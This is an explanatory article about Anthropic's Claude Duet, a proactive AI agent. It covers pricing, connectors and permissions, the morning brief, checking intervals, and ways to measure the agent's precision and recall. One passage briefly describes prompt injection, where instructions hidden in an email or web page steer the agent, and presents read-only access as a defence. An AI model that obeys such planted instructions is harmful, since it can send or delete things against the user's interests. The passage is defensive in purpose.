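# Claude Duet, Anthropic's proactive personal AI agent

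## What Claude Duet is and who can use it

Claude Duet is an app from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. It helps with email, calendars and office tasks, and unlike an ordinary chatbot, it starts some conversations itself. Users link accounts such as Gmail or QuickBooks, and Duet checks them during the day, sends a short message each morning about what needs attention, and carries out tasks that users give it. The work runs in the cloud, so it continues when the user's devices are off, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). Duet asks for approval before certain actions.

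Anthropic opened Duet to its first users on 21 October 2026. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet is a standalone app for iOS and Android that users can also reach at claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude. Only US subscribers to Pro or Max, two of Anthropic's paid plans for individuals, can join the waitlist for access. Anthropic says it built the app for professionals and small-business owners "with more on their plates than they can track."

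A subscription is therefore required but does not guarantee access. Anthropic sends invitations in waves, EconoTimes reported two days after the launch, and for now it excludes customers on Team and Enterprise, the plans it sells to organisations. This is odd for a product meant for working people, since a self-employed bookkeeper with a $20 subscription can join the queue but an employee whose firm pays for Claude cannot get Duet through that account.

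### Chatbots, agents and proactive agents

Anthropic calls Duet a "proactive agent". Suppose a client emails on Monday night asking to move Thursday's lunch to Friday, when the user has a school meeting at noon.

A chatbot does nothing until the user has read the email, noticed the clash and asked for a polite reply. It then writes the reply, and the user copies it into an email and changes the calendar by hand.

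An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, instead of only answering a question. Told to "find another time for lunch with this client", an agent would read the calendar, pick a free slot, draft the message and prepare a new invitation. But the user would still have to notice the problem and assign the task. A proactive agent looks for things to report or do without waiting for a prompt. It would find the client's email during one of its checks, compare it with the calendar, and message the user about the scheduling conflict, including a draft reply.

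A similar example for businesses comes from the Fortune article *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026), which described an assistant that finds unpaid invoices in connected accounts and drafts the reminders unasked, so users don't have to work out what to ask for. Duet also handles direct requests. Anthropic's examples range from scheduling a meeting to making a sales forecast or building a web app.

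Existing subscribers can use the memory, skills and apps they have set up in Claude from their first message to Claude Duet, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*. Memory is the facts Claude has kept from earlier conversations, and skills are saved instructions for work that the user repeats.

Anthropic calls Duet a "research preview", its term for an early release that is limited to a small group and may change in features and terms.

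### Plans, prices and shared usage limits

Duet costs nothing beyond the subscription during the preview. The subscriptions differ a good deal, and their names have changed since the launch. The table gives pre-tax prices from Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* as of late November 2026.

| Plan | Price per month | Usage allowance | Duet preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | No |
| Pro | $20, or $17 with a year paid up front | More than Free | By waitlist, US only |
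| Max | $100 | Five times Pro | By waitlist, US only |
| Ultra | $200 | Ten times Pro each week | Eligible at launch as "Max 20x" |

The last row needs explaining because Anthropic renamed the Max tiers after Duet came out. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that at the end of October, Max 5x became "Max" and Max 20x became "Ultra", with the same monthly prices and weekly allowances. The "Max plans" in the launch announcement therefore included both tiers. Duet's product page mentions only Pro and Max, so Ultra subscribers have to infer from the renaming that the offer still holds.

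A usage limit is the amount of model work that a subscription allows in a given period. Anthropic sets a five-hour limit and a weekly limit, though verified Ultra accounts no longer have the five-hour limit. How quickly someone reaches a limit depends on the model, the length of the chats and the size of the files. All three paid plans charge the same rate for weekly usage if Pro is paid monthly, at $20 a month for each Pro-sized weekly allowance. The more expensive plans also include extras, such as credits for developers.

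Duet draws on the same usage limits as ordinary Claude chats. Shao pointed out that its background checks count toward those limits even on days when the user sends no messages. A Pro subscriber who already reaches the weekly limit should expect to reach it sooner with Duet switched on. Someone who uses Claude lightly is in a better position, since Duet would use allowance that would otherwise go unused.

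Duet's future price is unknown. Anthropic had not disclosed a post-preview price when Shao wrote on 23 October, and the late November plan descriptions list no separate charge for it.

Anthropic also hasn't said how fast the waitlist will move. Shao suggested that computing capacity could affect the pace, and noted that Anthropic acknowledged in April that rapid growth was straining its infrastructure and hurting reliability. This is Fortune's inference. Anthropic has not linked the waitlist to a shortage of capacity, and a company might equally admit people in waves to catch faults while they affect few users.

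### The products that led to Duet

Anthropic had released most of Duet's parts in the nine months before October 2026. Nearly every release removed a reason for the user to be present while Claude worked. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), its running list of product changes.

The first part was Claude Cowork, which appeared on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Max subscribers with Mac computers. Anthropic already had an agent for programmers, Claude Code, and Cowork applied the same abilities to other office work. The user gave Claude access to a chosen folder, and Claude planned and carried out the job itself, reporting its progress, whereas a chatbot would have needed a prompt for each step. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) gave the examples of making an expense spreadsheet from a pile of screenshots and sensibly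 renaming every file in a messy downloads folder. Cowork ran on the user's own machine, so it stopped if the user closed their laptop.

On 25 February Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, which let a user set up a job once and have Cowork repeat it, for instance every Friday. This was a first step towards an agent that starts work unprompted, although the user still chose the task and the time.

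From March 17, Pro and Max subscribers could direct Cowork from a phone, through a single lasting conversation that kept track of its tasks. Computer use followed on March 23, letting Claude operate a computer through its screen by pointing, clicking and typing. VentureBeat reported that Claude treats this as a last resort because it is the slowest and most fragile way to work. If a connector exists (a link that lets Claude read from, and sometimes act in, another service), Claude uses that instead. According to Anthropic's help pages, fetching messages from the messaging service Slack takes seconds through the connector, while navigating Slack on the screen takes much longer and produces more errors. When Claude controls the screen, it also sees whatever is on display, including private documents. These drawbacks make Duet's reliance on connected accounts easier to understand.

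Anthropic released Claude Tag on 23 June, for Team and Enterprise customers only. Workers can tag Claude in a Slack conversation as they would a colleague and leave it with a task. According to Quartz (2026), Claude Tag replaced Anthropic's earlier Slack app. Cat Wu, who heads product for Claude Code and Cowork, said that many of the capabilities had existed before and that the form made the difference. Wu also said that an internal deployment had taken over reviewing and merging 65% of the product team's code changes. Shao noted that Claude Tag can follow a discussion and check back on unresolved tasks, which brings it closer to Duet than anything before it. However, Claude Tag works in a team's shared conversations, while Duet monitors one person's accounts.

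On 7 July, Anthropic began moving Cowork sessions to its own servers, so work continued after the user closed the laptop and scheduled tasks ran with no device online. Max subscribers got this first, in beta. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork breaks off the laptop and onto your phone* also reported usage data that Anthropic released with the change. Coding made up 8.7% of Cowork sessions, a strikingly small share for a tool descended from a programmer's agent, while business processes and written content dominated. This helps explain why Anthropic aimed Duet at people with invoices and payroll to deal with.

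On 16 September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary chat for Pro and Max subscribers. Until then, users had to decide in advance whether a request was a question or a task. After the merger, any conversation could become either, and existing chats, projects and connectors carried over. Enterprise customers received the merged version on 23 October (*Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026), two days after a Duet launch that excluded them.

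Before Duet, Claude could already work for hours on a remote computer, on a schedule, across a person's email and files, but the user still had to think of the task. Duet lets Claude make part of that choice. Competitors were moving in the same direction, and Meta's Muse (8 September) and OpenAI's Dots (29 September) both launched before Duet. Shao thought the launch might be defensive, meant to keep Claude subscribers from taking their daily errands to a rival.

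### Claude Opus 5.5 and the question of judgment

Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5, the first of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, which the company released on 22 September 2026, a month before the app. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. It had introduced Fable 5.1 three weeks earlier as one of the world's two most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5, which came out in July. The saving matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that reviews several accounts many times a week uses the model even when no one is talking to it.

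Anthropic designed Duet around Opus 5.5, although it had also released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, which it presented as lower-cost options. In its announcement, Anthropic attributes the app's usefulness to "judgment", meaning deciding what needs the user, what can wait and when to ask first.

A person who asks a chatbot a question already knows what they want to read about. A proactive agent like Duet has to choose which few of hundreds of emails and calendar entries to tell the user about. If it flags too much, the user stops reading its notifications. Flagging too little is worse, because the user may never learn of a message that Duet passed over. The agent also has to judge when to ask permission, since it saves no time if it asks about every small step, but may send something the user would have stopped if it asks too rarely.

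A model can be skilled at a task and still misjudge when to do it, for example by writing an excellent reply to the wrong email. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 covers "most work", which is too broad to show how well Opus 5.5 sorts a particular person's inbox, where the right answer depends on facts such as which client is about to leave. The claim about judgment is Anthropic's own, and only experience with the app can test it.

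### Access since the launch

Anthropic had admitted at least some people within days. *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (fig.blue, 2026), a personal blog post published on 29 October, describes using the app for real work. Two days later, the waitlist was still the only way to get access, according to *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* (Bonifacic, 2026), a guide on the technology site Engadget.

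At the start of December 2026, Duet still appears to have been limited to its launch group of invited US residents on Pro or Max plans. Anthropic's release notes, last updated on 12 November, don't mention Duet after 21 October, and the late-November price list shows no change.

Anthropic announced two other November releases as features of Claude, though they are easy to mistake for additions to Duet. Personal Finance, released on 5 November, lets US subscribers link bank and credit card accounts to Claude and ask about their money. Claude Meetings, released on 12 November, has Claude join Google Meet calls and take notes for Team and Enterprise customers.

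Cowork is the nearest precedent for how long the preview might last. Anthropic extended it from Max to Pro after four days and made it generally available on 9 April, just under three months after its debut. Duet opened to both plans at once, and by 5 December it had been in preview for just over six weeks. Anthropic has given no date for the next step.

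## Connecting accounts and setting what Duet can reach

Duet can warn a user about a client's email or an unpaid invoice only if the user has connected the account that holds it. It uses Claude's existing connectors and, as fig.blue noted, discourages users from sharing passwords. Anthropic's main help page on connectors covers ordinary Claude chats, Cowork and the mobile apps but doesn't mention Duet, so some details below may differ in the new app.

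### How a connector works

The user opens "Customize", then "Connectors", picks a service from the directory and clicks "Connect". According to Anthropic, most connectors use OAuth 2.0, a common standard that gives one program access to an account on another without sharing the password. The user signs in on the service's own page, sees the requested permissions, and accepts or refuses them. Accepting gives Claude limited access, for instance to read email. Anthropic says Duet never directly sees the password or the sign-in token.

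Claude then receives a list of tools, each a single action it can request, such as searching a mailbox or creating a calendar event. The list comes from a server, a program that connects Claude to the service. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) explains that the server publishes the tools and Claude discovers them. When Duet needs last week's messages from a client, it calls the email search tool with the client's name and the dates, and the server returns the messages it finds.

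Claude and the services it connects to both follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched two years ago for connecting AI agents to the systems where data is kept. A company can therefore build one server that Claude can use without custom programming. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), a server can now also supply skills, which are instructions Claude follows for longer jobs. Shopify's server, for example, helps Claude design and update a merchant's online shop. Server-supplied skills are in beta and on by default for Pro and Max. They update with the server, so they can change without the user installing anything.

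Claude has the same permissions as the user in each service. Anthropic says Claude can't use a connector to reach a file the user can't open. The exception is a custom connector with a shared credential, which gives Claude access to whatever that credential can open.

This limit still allows broad access, because most employees can open far more than they ever look at. With a work account, the Microsoft 365 connector searches every site the user can open in SharePoint, Microsoft's store for company documents, and nobody can restrict it to chosen sites. It also searches any shared mailboxes the user can open.

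### Tools that read and tools that write

A read tool fetches information, and a write tool changes something. The Microsoft 365 connector began with only read tools. The security company PromptArmor lists seven of them, including searches of email, calendars, documents and Teams chats. Anthropic added write tools in July 2026 and Teams messaging in September. Anthropic's security guide now lists 35 write tools for work accounts. These tools can send email, delete calendar events, replace a file's contents and create inbox rules.

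Each tool needs a matching Microsoft permission. Searching email requires Mail.Read, saving a draft requires Mail.ReadWrite, and sending requires Mail.Send. A user can also switch off individual tools in Claude's settings, for example to let Claude draft replies but not send them.

Default access depends on the type of account. According to Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365*, an employer's administrator must approve the connector before anyone at the company can use it with a work account, even someone with their own Pro subscription. Access is then read-only until the administrator enables writing. A personal Outlook.com or Hotmail account needs no administrator, and its write tools are on unless the user turns them off. A self-employed person with a personal account therefore starts with broader access than an employee with a work account, and has no IT department to question it.

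With both kinds of account, Claude can't send attachments, deleted files go to the recycle bin, and emails that Claude sends carry a hidden label identifying them as the work of an agent. Calendar invitations don't carry this label.

### The Claude Marketplace

Users find connectors and plugins in the Claude Marketplace, Anthropic's directory. A plugin bundles connectors, skills or both into one installation. Anthropic gives the example of a plugin for the design program Figma that contains the connection and the skills for turning designs into working products.

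The directory's size is uncertain. *Claudeを「置き場」にしてしまう発想* (claudenewsjp, 2026), a short Japanese commentary from 27 September, cited a BleepingComputer headline that gave more than 2,000 plugins and connectors. Reports of Duet's launch in October gave more than 6,000. The directory may have grown quickly, or the two figures may count different things. Either way, a user needs only the handful of services that hold their own work, and the directory includes the best-known suppliers, Google, Microsoft, Atlassian, Notion and Salesforce.

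Outside developers with a paid Claude plan can publish in the directory, according to Blanco's *Anthropic abre el portal de plugins para Claude* (2026). They submit either a single connector or a plugin through a portal that Anthropic opened on 25 September.

Anthropic's publishing rules require plugin developers to submit their code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and to make it public before the listing goes live. Developers must also say whether the plugin reads personal data, where it sends data and how long it keeps that data. Anthropic then runs an automated security scan, after which a plugin can pass, fail or be held for human review. By default, a reviewer publishes each version that passes, but Anthropic can allow later versions to go live automatically after the scan, so an update may reach users without anyone at Anthropic having read it.

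The review also can't verify what a plugin loads from elsewhere. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026) reported that when Anthropic opened a directory of Claude Code plugins in May, it warned that even listed plugins may load unverified outside software. A listed plugin deserves more trust than a file from a stranger, but the developer's reputation still matters.

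Add-ons from outside the directory get less checking. The directory has its own malware scan, but only Enterprise customers get one for skills and plugins they upload themselves. Duet's users are all on individual plans, so they don't get this protection. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticizes this gap but overstates it by saying that Anthropic scans add-ons only for Enterprise customers. Custom connectors carry a similar risk because Anthropic hasn't verified the services behind them.

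### What carries over from Claude, and how to remove it

Carrying over memory, skills and connected apps saves the user from setting everything up again, but Duet then starts with access the user may have granted for another reason. Someone who connected a work mailbox in spring to find one contract may have forgotten it is still connected. In ordinary Claude, that connector stays idle until the user asks a question or a scheduled task needs it. Duet checks connected accounts during the day, so old connections are worth reviewing before the first brief.

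A user can disconnect a service under "Customize" and "Connectors". For a personal Microsoft account, the permission stays active at Microsoft until the user removes it there too. Disconnecting stops further access, but Anthropic keeps results that are already part of a stored chat.

Anthropic says memory is on by default for Pro and Max subscribers. The user can view, edit or delete anything Claude remembers under "Settings" and then "Memory", where items are sorted by topic. Memory excludes subjects such as health and beliefs unless the user chooses to include them.

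Memory can also affect how Claude uses a connected app. Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps* gives the example of a user who once mentioned having a dog and later asks for a hike. Claude can then search the trail app for routes that allow dogs. But an outdated memory, such as a former client's preferences, could mislead Duet. The app can't access the user's other conversations, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on data from connected apps.

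### Deciding what to connect

Email and a calendar are good accounts for most people to connect first, since many of the problems Duet might catch involve both. In the earlier example of the client who wants to move lunch to Friday, Duet would need both to spot the clash. But an inbox is often a person's most revealing account, with medical letters and password resets among the business messages. A cautious user could connect only the calendar for a few days, accept a less informative brief, and add email once Duet's behaviour is familiar. Accounting software can wait until the user has a particular job for it.

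Read-only access is enough for a morning brief. It also limits the damage from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page, because Duet can't send or delete anything through an account it can only read. Write access lets Duet save drafts and move meetings as well.

Mistakes with write tools can reach other people immediately. When Claude creates or changes a calendar event, Microsoft automatically notifies everyone invited, according to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*. A wrong inbox rule could be worse, because it might hide a client's messages for weeks. A sensible compromise is to allow drafts but leave sending, deleting and inbox rules off until they are needed.

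Connecting both work and personal accounts lets Duet notice that a client meeting overlaps with a school event. It also gives Duet access to both an employer's documents and a family's private messages, so it could include a work detail in a message to family, or the reverse. Employees should check their company's rules before connecting a work account. The Microsoft 365 connector's requests appear in the employer's audit log, so the company can see which items Claude opened and when.

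Users can't always connect every account they want. Claude connects to only one Microsoft account at a time, so a person with both a work and a personal Outlook account must pick one, but they can connect a work Outlook account and a personal Gmail account together. Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can also block staff from connecting work accounts to Claude accounts outside the company. Because Duet runs only on individual subscriptions for now, employees at companies that do this can't use it with their work email. A self-employed person with separate accounts could start with the business one and add only their personal calendar, which would catch most scheduling clashes without giving Duet access to private mail.

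Duet divides work into channels, which are separate conversations for different projects. fig.blue describes letting only particular channels access a GitHub repository, the folder that holds a project's code. A channel for one client can then use only that client's code. The top level of Duet, which oversees all the channels, has no direct access to the code.

When connecting GitHub, the user can grant Claude access to all repositories or only specific ones. Choosing specific ones protects the rest even if a channel is later set up badly. Each channel also has its own access setting, and attaching the wrong repository to a channel could lead Duet to copy one client's code into another's project.

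Duet's channels can see and refer to one another, however, so a limit on code access doesn't necessarily keep a confidential conversation within its channel. The fig.blue account also covers only GitHub, and the same limits may not work for email or files. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, an administrator similarly grants each repository to the channels that need it. Anthropic's *Work with GitHub* suggests asking Claude Tag what it can access from the current channel, and the same question is worth trying in Duet.

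### Signs of a poor setup

A missing permission often produces an error, but users can also mistake an incomplete brief for a sign of a quiet day. Claude finds a SharePoint file only if the company's search index has marked it as a document, and Anthropic notes that unmarked files produce no error. The best check is to ask Duet to find an email, an appointment and a file that the user knows exist.

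The table lists common faults with the Microsoft 365 connector, based on Anthropic's help pages.

| What the user sees | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The brief never mentions one account | The account has no connector, or its tools are off | Check "Customize", then "Connectors" |
| Old emails don't turn up | They are in a separate online archive, which Claude doesn't search | Move them back to the main mailbox |
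| Claude finds a OneNote notebook but can't open it | The connector doesn't support OneNote | Export the pages to Word or PDF |
| Claude can read email but not draft it | Write tools are off, or the connection is older than they are | Enable them, then disconnect and reconnect |
| "Failed to call tool" | An administrator may have withdrawn a permission | Ask for it back, or switch off that tool |
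| "Missing scope" | The company gave its consent before the connector needed this permission | Ask the administrator to consent again |

The last remedy, consenting again, grants all the connector's permissions, including write permissions, so an administrator who had withdrawn some of them must withdraw them again.

A company's security rules can also break a connection that worked at first. Claude's requests come from Anthropic's servers, so a rule that allows sign-ins only from the office network will block them, sometimes days after the user connected.

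Anthropic suggests testing write access safely by asking Claude to draft an email to you without sending it. If that works and a task still stops, the fault may be in Duet. fig.blue reported that repository access sometimes failed to attach after the user had granted it. Retrying the task is safer than granting wider access, which may not fix the fault and is easy to forget.

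## The morning brief and the checks during the day

Duet sends the user a brief on their connected accounts every morning. It then checks the accounts every few hours and messages the user if it finds something that shouldn't wait for the next brief.

### What the brief contains

The sample brief on Anthropic's product page, for the owner of an imaginary chain of cafés, has five items.

| Subject | News | What Duet has prepared |
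|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A candidate's other job offer expires at 6 p.m. | Meetings with all three finalists that day, with invitations ready |
| Contract | A customer wants changes to a $410,000 renewal, including 60 days to pay | A summary of the changes |
| New café | The Chicago branch opens on 14 November and needs a $640 health permit | The completed county form |
| Fundraising | An investment firm meets on Thursday at 10 | A slide deck with the latest quarter's figures, two slides of which need a look |
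| Customers | 27 delivery orders went wrong over the weekend, 19 of them from Valencia | Draft refunds |

Every item pairs a piece of news with a next step, so the owner can act on it in the same conversation. Duet gives more detail when the owner takes up an item. The line about Chicago, for instance, is based on a 41-item checklist for the opening. Of those items, 33 are done or on track, Duet is watching 7, and 1 needs the owner that day.

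Leaving out the other 40 keeps the brief short, but the owner then depends on Duet being right to leave them out. For example, the espresso machine's installation has slipped to 10 November, four days before the opening. Duet calls this "tight" but workable, and mentions it only in the follow-up. Some owners would want to read that first, because the café can't do much business without the machine.

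The sample is marketing material, and nearly all of its items have a deadline or a sum of money attached, which makes them easier to rank than most people's email. A polite note from a client who has begun to look elsewhere is harder to rank because it matters but mentions no deadline or money.

### Checks every few hours

Anthropic says that after the brief, Duet "goes quiet until something needs you". It also sends a message when it finishes a task or needs a decision.

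Duet checks the accounts every few hours rather than continuously, so an email that arrives just after a check waits for the next one. The Stochastic Parrot's *Every's "Always-on" Claude Duet Label Meets a Metered Every-Few-Hours Interval* (2026) found five outlets that reported this interval, though the publication Every called Duet "always-on".

Anthropic's reason is that Duet shares usage limits with the rest of Claude. It told Shao that continual checking would make users reach those limits much faster.

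"Every few hours" is not exact, so the numbers below are only an illustration. They assume that Duet checks at even intervals, day and night, and that an email is equally likely to arrive at any moment. On those assumptions, an email waits half the interval on average and the whole interval at most.

| Time between checks | Checks a day | Average wait | Longest wait | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
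| 3 hours | 8 | 90 minutes | 3 hours | 1× |
| 1 hour | 24 | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 3× |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 6× |

The last column assumes that every check costs the same. In practice, there is less new email to read after 30 minutes than after three hours, so the increase would probably be smaller. Suppose half the cost of a three-hour check comes from reading new items and half from fixed work, such as loading the user's memory and calling each connector. Checking every 30 minutes would multiply only the fixed half by six, making the daily cost 3.5 times as high.

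For most office work, a 90-minute delay does little harm. In the earlier example, the client's email about Thursday's lunch came on Monday night, so even Tuesday's brief would leave two days to reply. The delay matters when a reply is needed in less time than the interval between checks. If a client writes at a random moment and needs an answer within an hour, a three-hourly check has a one in three chance of falling within that hour. Users are therefore better off keeping their ordinary email and calendar notifications on for anything this urgent, such as a meeting that moves at short notice.

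### When a message is worth the interruption

At each check, Duet has to decide whether anything it has found justifies a message now. A simple rule from decision theory makes the trade-off clear. An assistant should interrupt when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the item matters, *L* is the loss if the user misses it, and *C* is the cost of the interruption. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the threshold: interrupt when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

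Suppose that reading a message and getting back to work takes 2 minutes, and that fixing the problems caused by missing an important item would take 30 minutes. The threshold is then 2/30, or about 7%, so an assistant that follows the rule would send the message even if it were 90% sure that the item didn't matter.

At a probability of 1 in 15, the user breaks even, spending 30 minutes reading 15 messages to find one that saves 30 minutes. But few people would put up with 14 useless messages for each useful one. They would mute the app and miss the useful message too. A realistic *C* has to include this loss of attention to later messages. If that raises *C* to 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 33%.

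*L* also needs care, because Duet can usually save an item for the next brief. *L* is then only the extra harm from the user hearing about it tomorrow instead of today. An invoice due on Friday can wait from Tuesday afternoon until Wednesday's brief, even if it certainly matters, because the delay does no harm. But a client's request to move Wednesday's 8 a.m. meeting can't wait, because the brief might arrive too late.

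The approach goes back to Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and his paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could prepare the calendar entry. It compared the expected value of acting, asking the user first and doing nothing, and it asked when the probability fell between a low and a high threshold. LookOut also estimated from a message's length how long the user would need to read it, so that it didn't offer help too early. Duet does a much broader version of the same job.

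Opus 5.5 may not calculate any such number when it sorts an inbox, but the rule helps explain why different products need different thresholds. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* says of the company's Slack agent that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one", and Anthropic designed Claude Tag to stay silent on most messages in most channels. An unneeded message in a channel of ten people can take 2 minutes of each person's time, or 20 minutes in all. With the same 30-minute loss, the threshold is 67%. Duet interrupts only one person, who may have no colleague to catch what it misses, so it should speak up more readily.

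### Changing how often Duet writes, and about what

There is little public information about Duet's notification settings. In *Claude Duet feels more like a productized inbox than a real agent*, the blogger claudenews (2026) refers to an article that mentioned controls for message frequency and topics, but doesn't name the article or describe the controls. claudenews also thought a product that needs so much tuning might be closer to a notifier than an assistant. That seems harsh, since a new human assistant also has to learn which clients the boss always wants to hear from.

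How often Duet sends messages is separate from how often it checks the user's accounts. A user who asks for fewer messages won't necessarily use less of their usage allowance, because Duet may check just as often and report less. Asking for more messages wouldn't make the next check happen sooner.

Users can start by telling Duet in ordinary language what they want. An instruction works best if it covers what deserves a message the same day, what can wait for the brief and what to leave out. The café owner might write: "Message me the same day if a customer threatens to cancel or an appointment within 24 hours changes. Put late deliveries in the morning brief. Leave out newsletters and supplier offers." This is easier to follow than "only tell me about important things", which leaves Duet to guess what the owner finds important. The user can check in Claude's memory settings whether Duet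 has kept the instruction.

Claude has had a quiet-hours setting since July, under "Settings" and "Time and focus", according to Anthropic's release notes. The setting predates Duet by three months and may not hold back Duet's messages. The phone's do-not-disturb mode is a safer way to get an undisturbed evening.

### Errors of urgency

Anthropic warns that Duet can misread a thread or misjudge how urgent something is. *Claude Duet looks like an inbox with a conscience* (claudenews, 2026) notes that the company also acknowledges Duet can miss things that arrive between checks. A better model could reduce the misreadings and misjudgments, but it wouldn't reduce the misses unless it also made checks cheap enough to run more often.

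Urgency is hard to judge from a message's wording alone because senders exaggerate or understate it. A supplier may write "URGENT: final notice" above a discount offer, while a valuable client may write "no rush, just wondering where we are" two days before choosing another firm. To rank these messages correctly, Duet has to know who the senders are and what they usually write.

Duet can also make mistakes with email threads. Someone may ask for an answer by noon in the first email, then write in the sixth that the matter is settled. If people settle it by phone instead, Duet can't see that, so the thread still appears to need a reply. Small details such as time zones can also cause mistakes. In the sample brief, the candidate's offer expires at 6 p.m., but if the other employer is in New York and the café owner is in Chicago, the real deadline might be 5 p.m. Chicago time.

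Before doing anything expensive or hard to undo, a user should open the original email and check the date, the sender and the last reply. *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (Owen, 2026) suggests starting with low-stakes tasks and continuing to check how Duet sorts items.

### Research on proactive assistants

None of the studies below tested Duet, but they show how to measure the same kinds of error. Two especially useful measures are precision, the share of an assistant's alerts that were worth sending, and recall, the share of important things that it raised.

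*ProAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built on real-world data, treats recall this way, as coverage of the user's actual needs. The benchmark gives an assistant a sequence of screenshots and information about the user. The assistant first decides whether the user needs help, and then what help to offer. Separating these steps distinguishes a failure to notice a problem from a poor response to it. However, the assistants in *ProAgentBench* monitor the screen in real time, so good results wouldn't show how well an assistant works when it looks only every few hours.

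*Proactive Agent* (Lu et al., 2025) introduced an earlier benchmark. The researchers collected records of people's computer activity, generated predictions of what help each person might want, and asked human annotators to accept or reject them. They trained a model to imitate the annotators' decisions so it could grade other assistants automatically, and assembled a dataset of 6,790 events. The best assistant, which they had trained on this data, scored 66.47% out of a possible 100% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The models in the study are much weaker than Opus 5.5, so the figure is a poor guide to Duet's accuracy, but it does show that even the best assistant tested made frequent mistakes about when people wanted help.

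*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test whether a trained network can make that decision instead of an LLM, or large language model, the kind of AI that powers Claude. The network works from a graph of the items in the user's activity and the relations between them. The question bears on Duet's checking interval because running an LLM at every check uses up the allowance. If this worked for email and calendars, an app could run a filter that needs little computing power every few minutes and call the LLM only when something looked important. The risk is that the filter would discard the items that need careful reading, such as the "no rush" email from a departing client.

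*ProACT* (2026) gives an assistant credit for staying silent when that is the right choice. It studies an agent that follows a group conversation and steps in only when it diagnoses a breakdown in the group's work. An AI judge decides whether each action was appropriate, concise and non-interruptive, and rates the quality of visible messages from 1 to 5. The study compares the agent with a chatbot that responds directly every time, which is a rather easy baseline to beat on when to stay silent. People in the middle of a discussion may also be less patient than an AI judge reading the transcript.

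*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which cites Horvitz among its predecessors, gives an agent a budget of the user's attention for each task and studies how the agent uses it. It compares agents that interrupt equally often, as well as agents whose interruptions place the same total burden on the user. It also collects human judgments of that burden. Distinguishing the number of interruptions from their burden would be useful for Duet too. "Shall I send this invitation?" takes a few seconds to answer, while "What should we tell investors about lost subscribers?" might take half an hour, but each counts as one interruption. However, the study deals with questions during a task, when the user who assigned it at least expects to hear about it.

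### A two-week test

A user can measure Duet's precision and recall with a notebook and about ten minutes each evening. They need a separate way to find out what mattered, so the test only works if they keep reading their email and calendar as before for two weeks.

The first step is to decide what counts as important. A reasonable definition is "something that would have made me lose at least 30 minutes, money or a client's goodwill if I had learned of it too late". Writing this down beforehand stops the user from deciding afterwards that whatever Duet flagged must have been important.

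Each evening, the user goes through the day's email and appointments and lists the items that meet the definition, ideally before rereading Duet's messages. They then add everything Duet flagged, in the brief or during the day, and mark which flags were right. An item flagged too late to act on counts as a miss. Messages about tasks the user assigned don't count, since the test covers only what Duet finds by itself. The user should not change Duet's instructions until the test ends, or the two weeks won't be comparable.

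Suppose that 6 items mattered over the two weeks. Duet flagged 8 items, and 5 of those flags were right.

| | Mattered | Didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Duet flagged it | 5 | 3 |
| Duet didn't flag it | 1 | Everything else |

In the first row, 5 of the 8 flags were right, so precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. In the first column, Duet found 5 of the 6 items that mattered, so recall is 5/6, or about 83%.

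The overall share of correct decisions would be a much worse measure. If the user received 400 emails and appointments in those two weeks, Duet's 4 mistakes would mean it was right 99% of the time. But an app that never sent a message would have been right on 394 of them, or 98.5%, despite missing all 6 that mattered.

Whether the result is good enough depends on how much time the flags save compared with how long they take to read. In the earlier example, the 8 flags took 16 minutes to read, and the 5 correct ones prevented up to 150 minutes of trouble. If the user would have missed all 5 problems, Duet saved a net 134 minutes. If they would have caught 4 of them anyway, the net saving was only 14 minutes. It therefore helps to note beside each correct flag whether the user already knew about the problem.

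A two-week test includes few important items, so its results are imprecise. Duet caught 5 of 6, a recall of 83%, but one more miss would have lowered that to 67%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The test can show whether Duet misses most items, but it is too small to distinguish good recall from very good recall. Someone who gets few important emails would need to run it for longer.

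The user can also roughly estimate the checking interval by noting in the notebook when each item arrived and when Duet sent a same-day message about it. The average delay should be about half the interval, so an average of two hours would suggest a check every four hours. The average should exclude items that Duet saved for the morning brief.

### Why missed items are harder to notice

Users see false alarms on their phones and can dismiss them in seconds. A missed item produces no message, so users learn of it only if something goes wrong later, and they may then blame the client or the post. Users never discover some misses, such as an enquiry from a new customer who got no reply and hired someone else. Without the evening review, the café owner in the example would know about the 3 false alarms but might never hear of the missed item.

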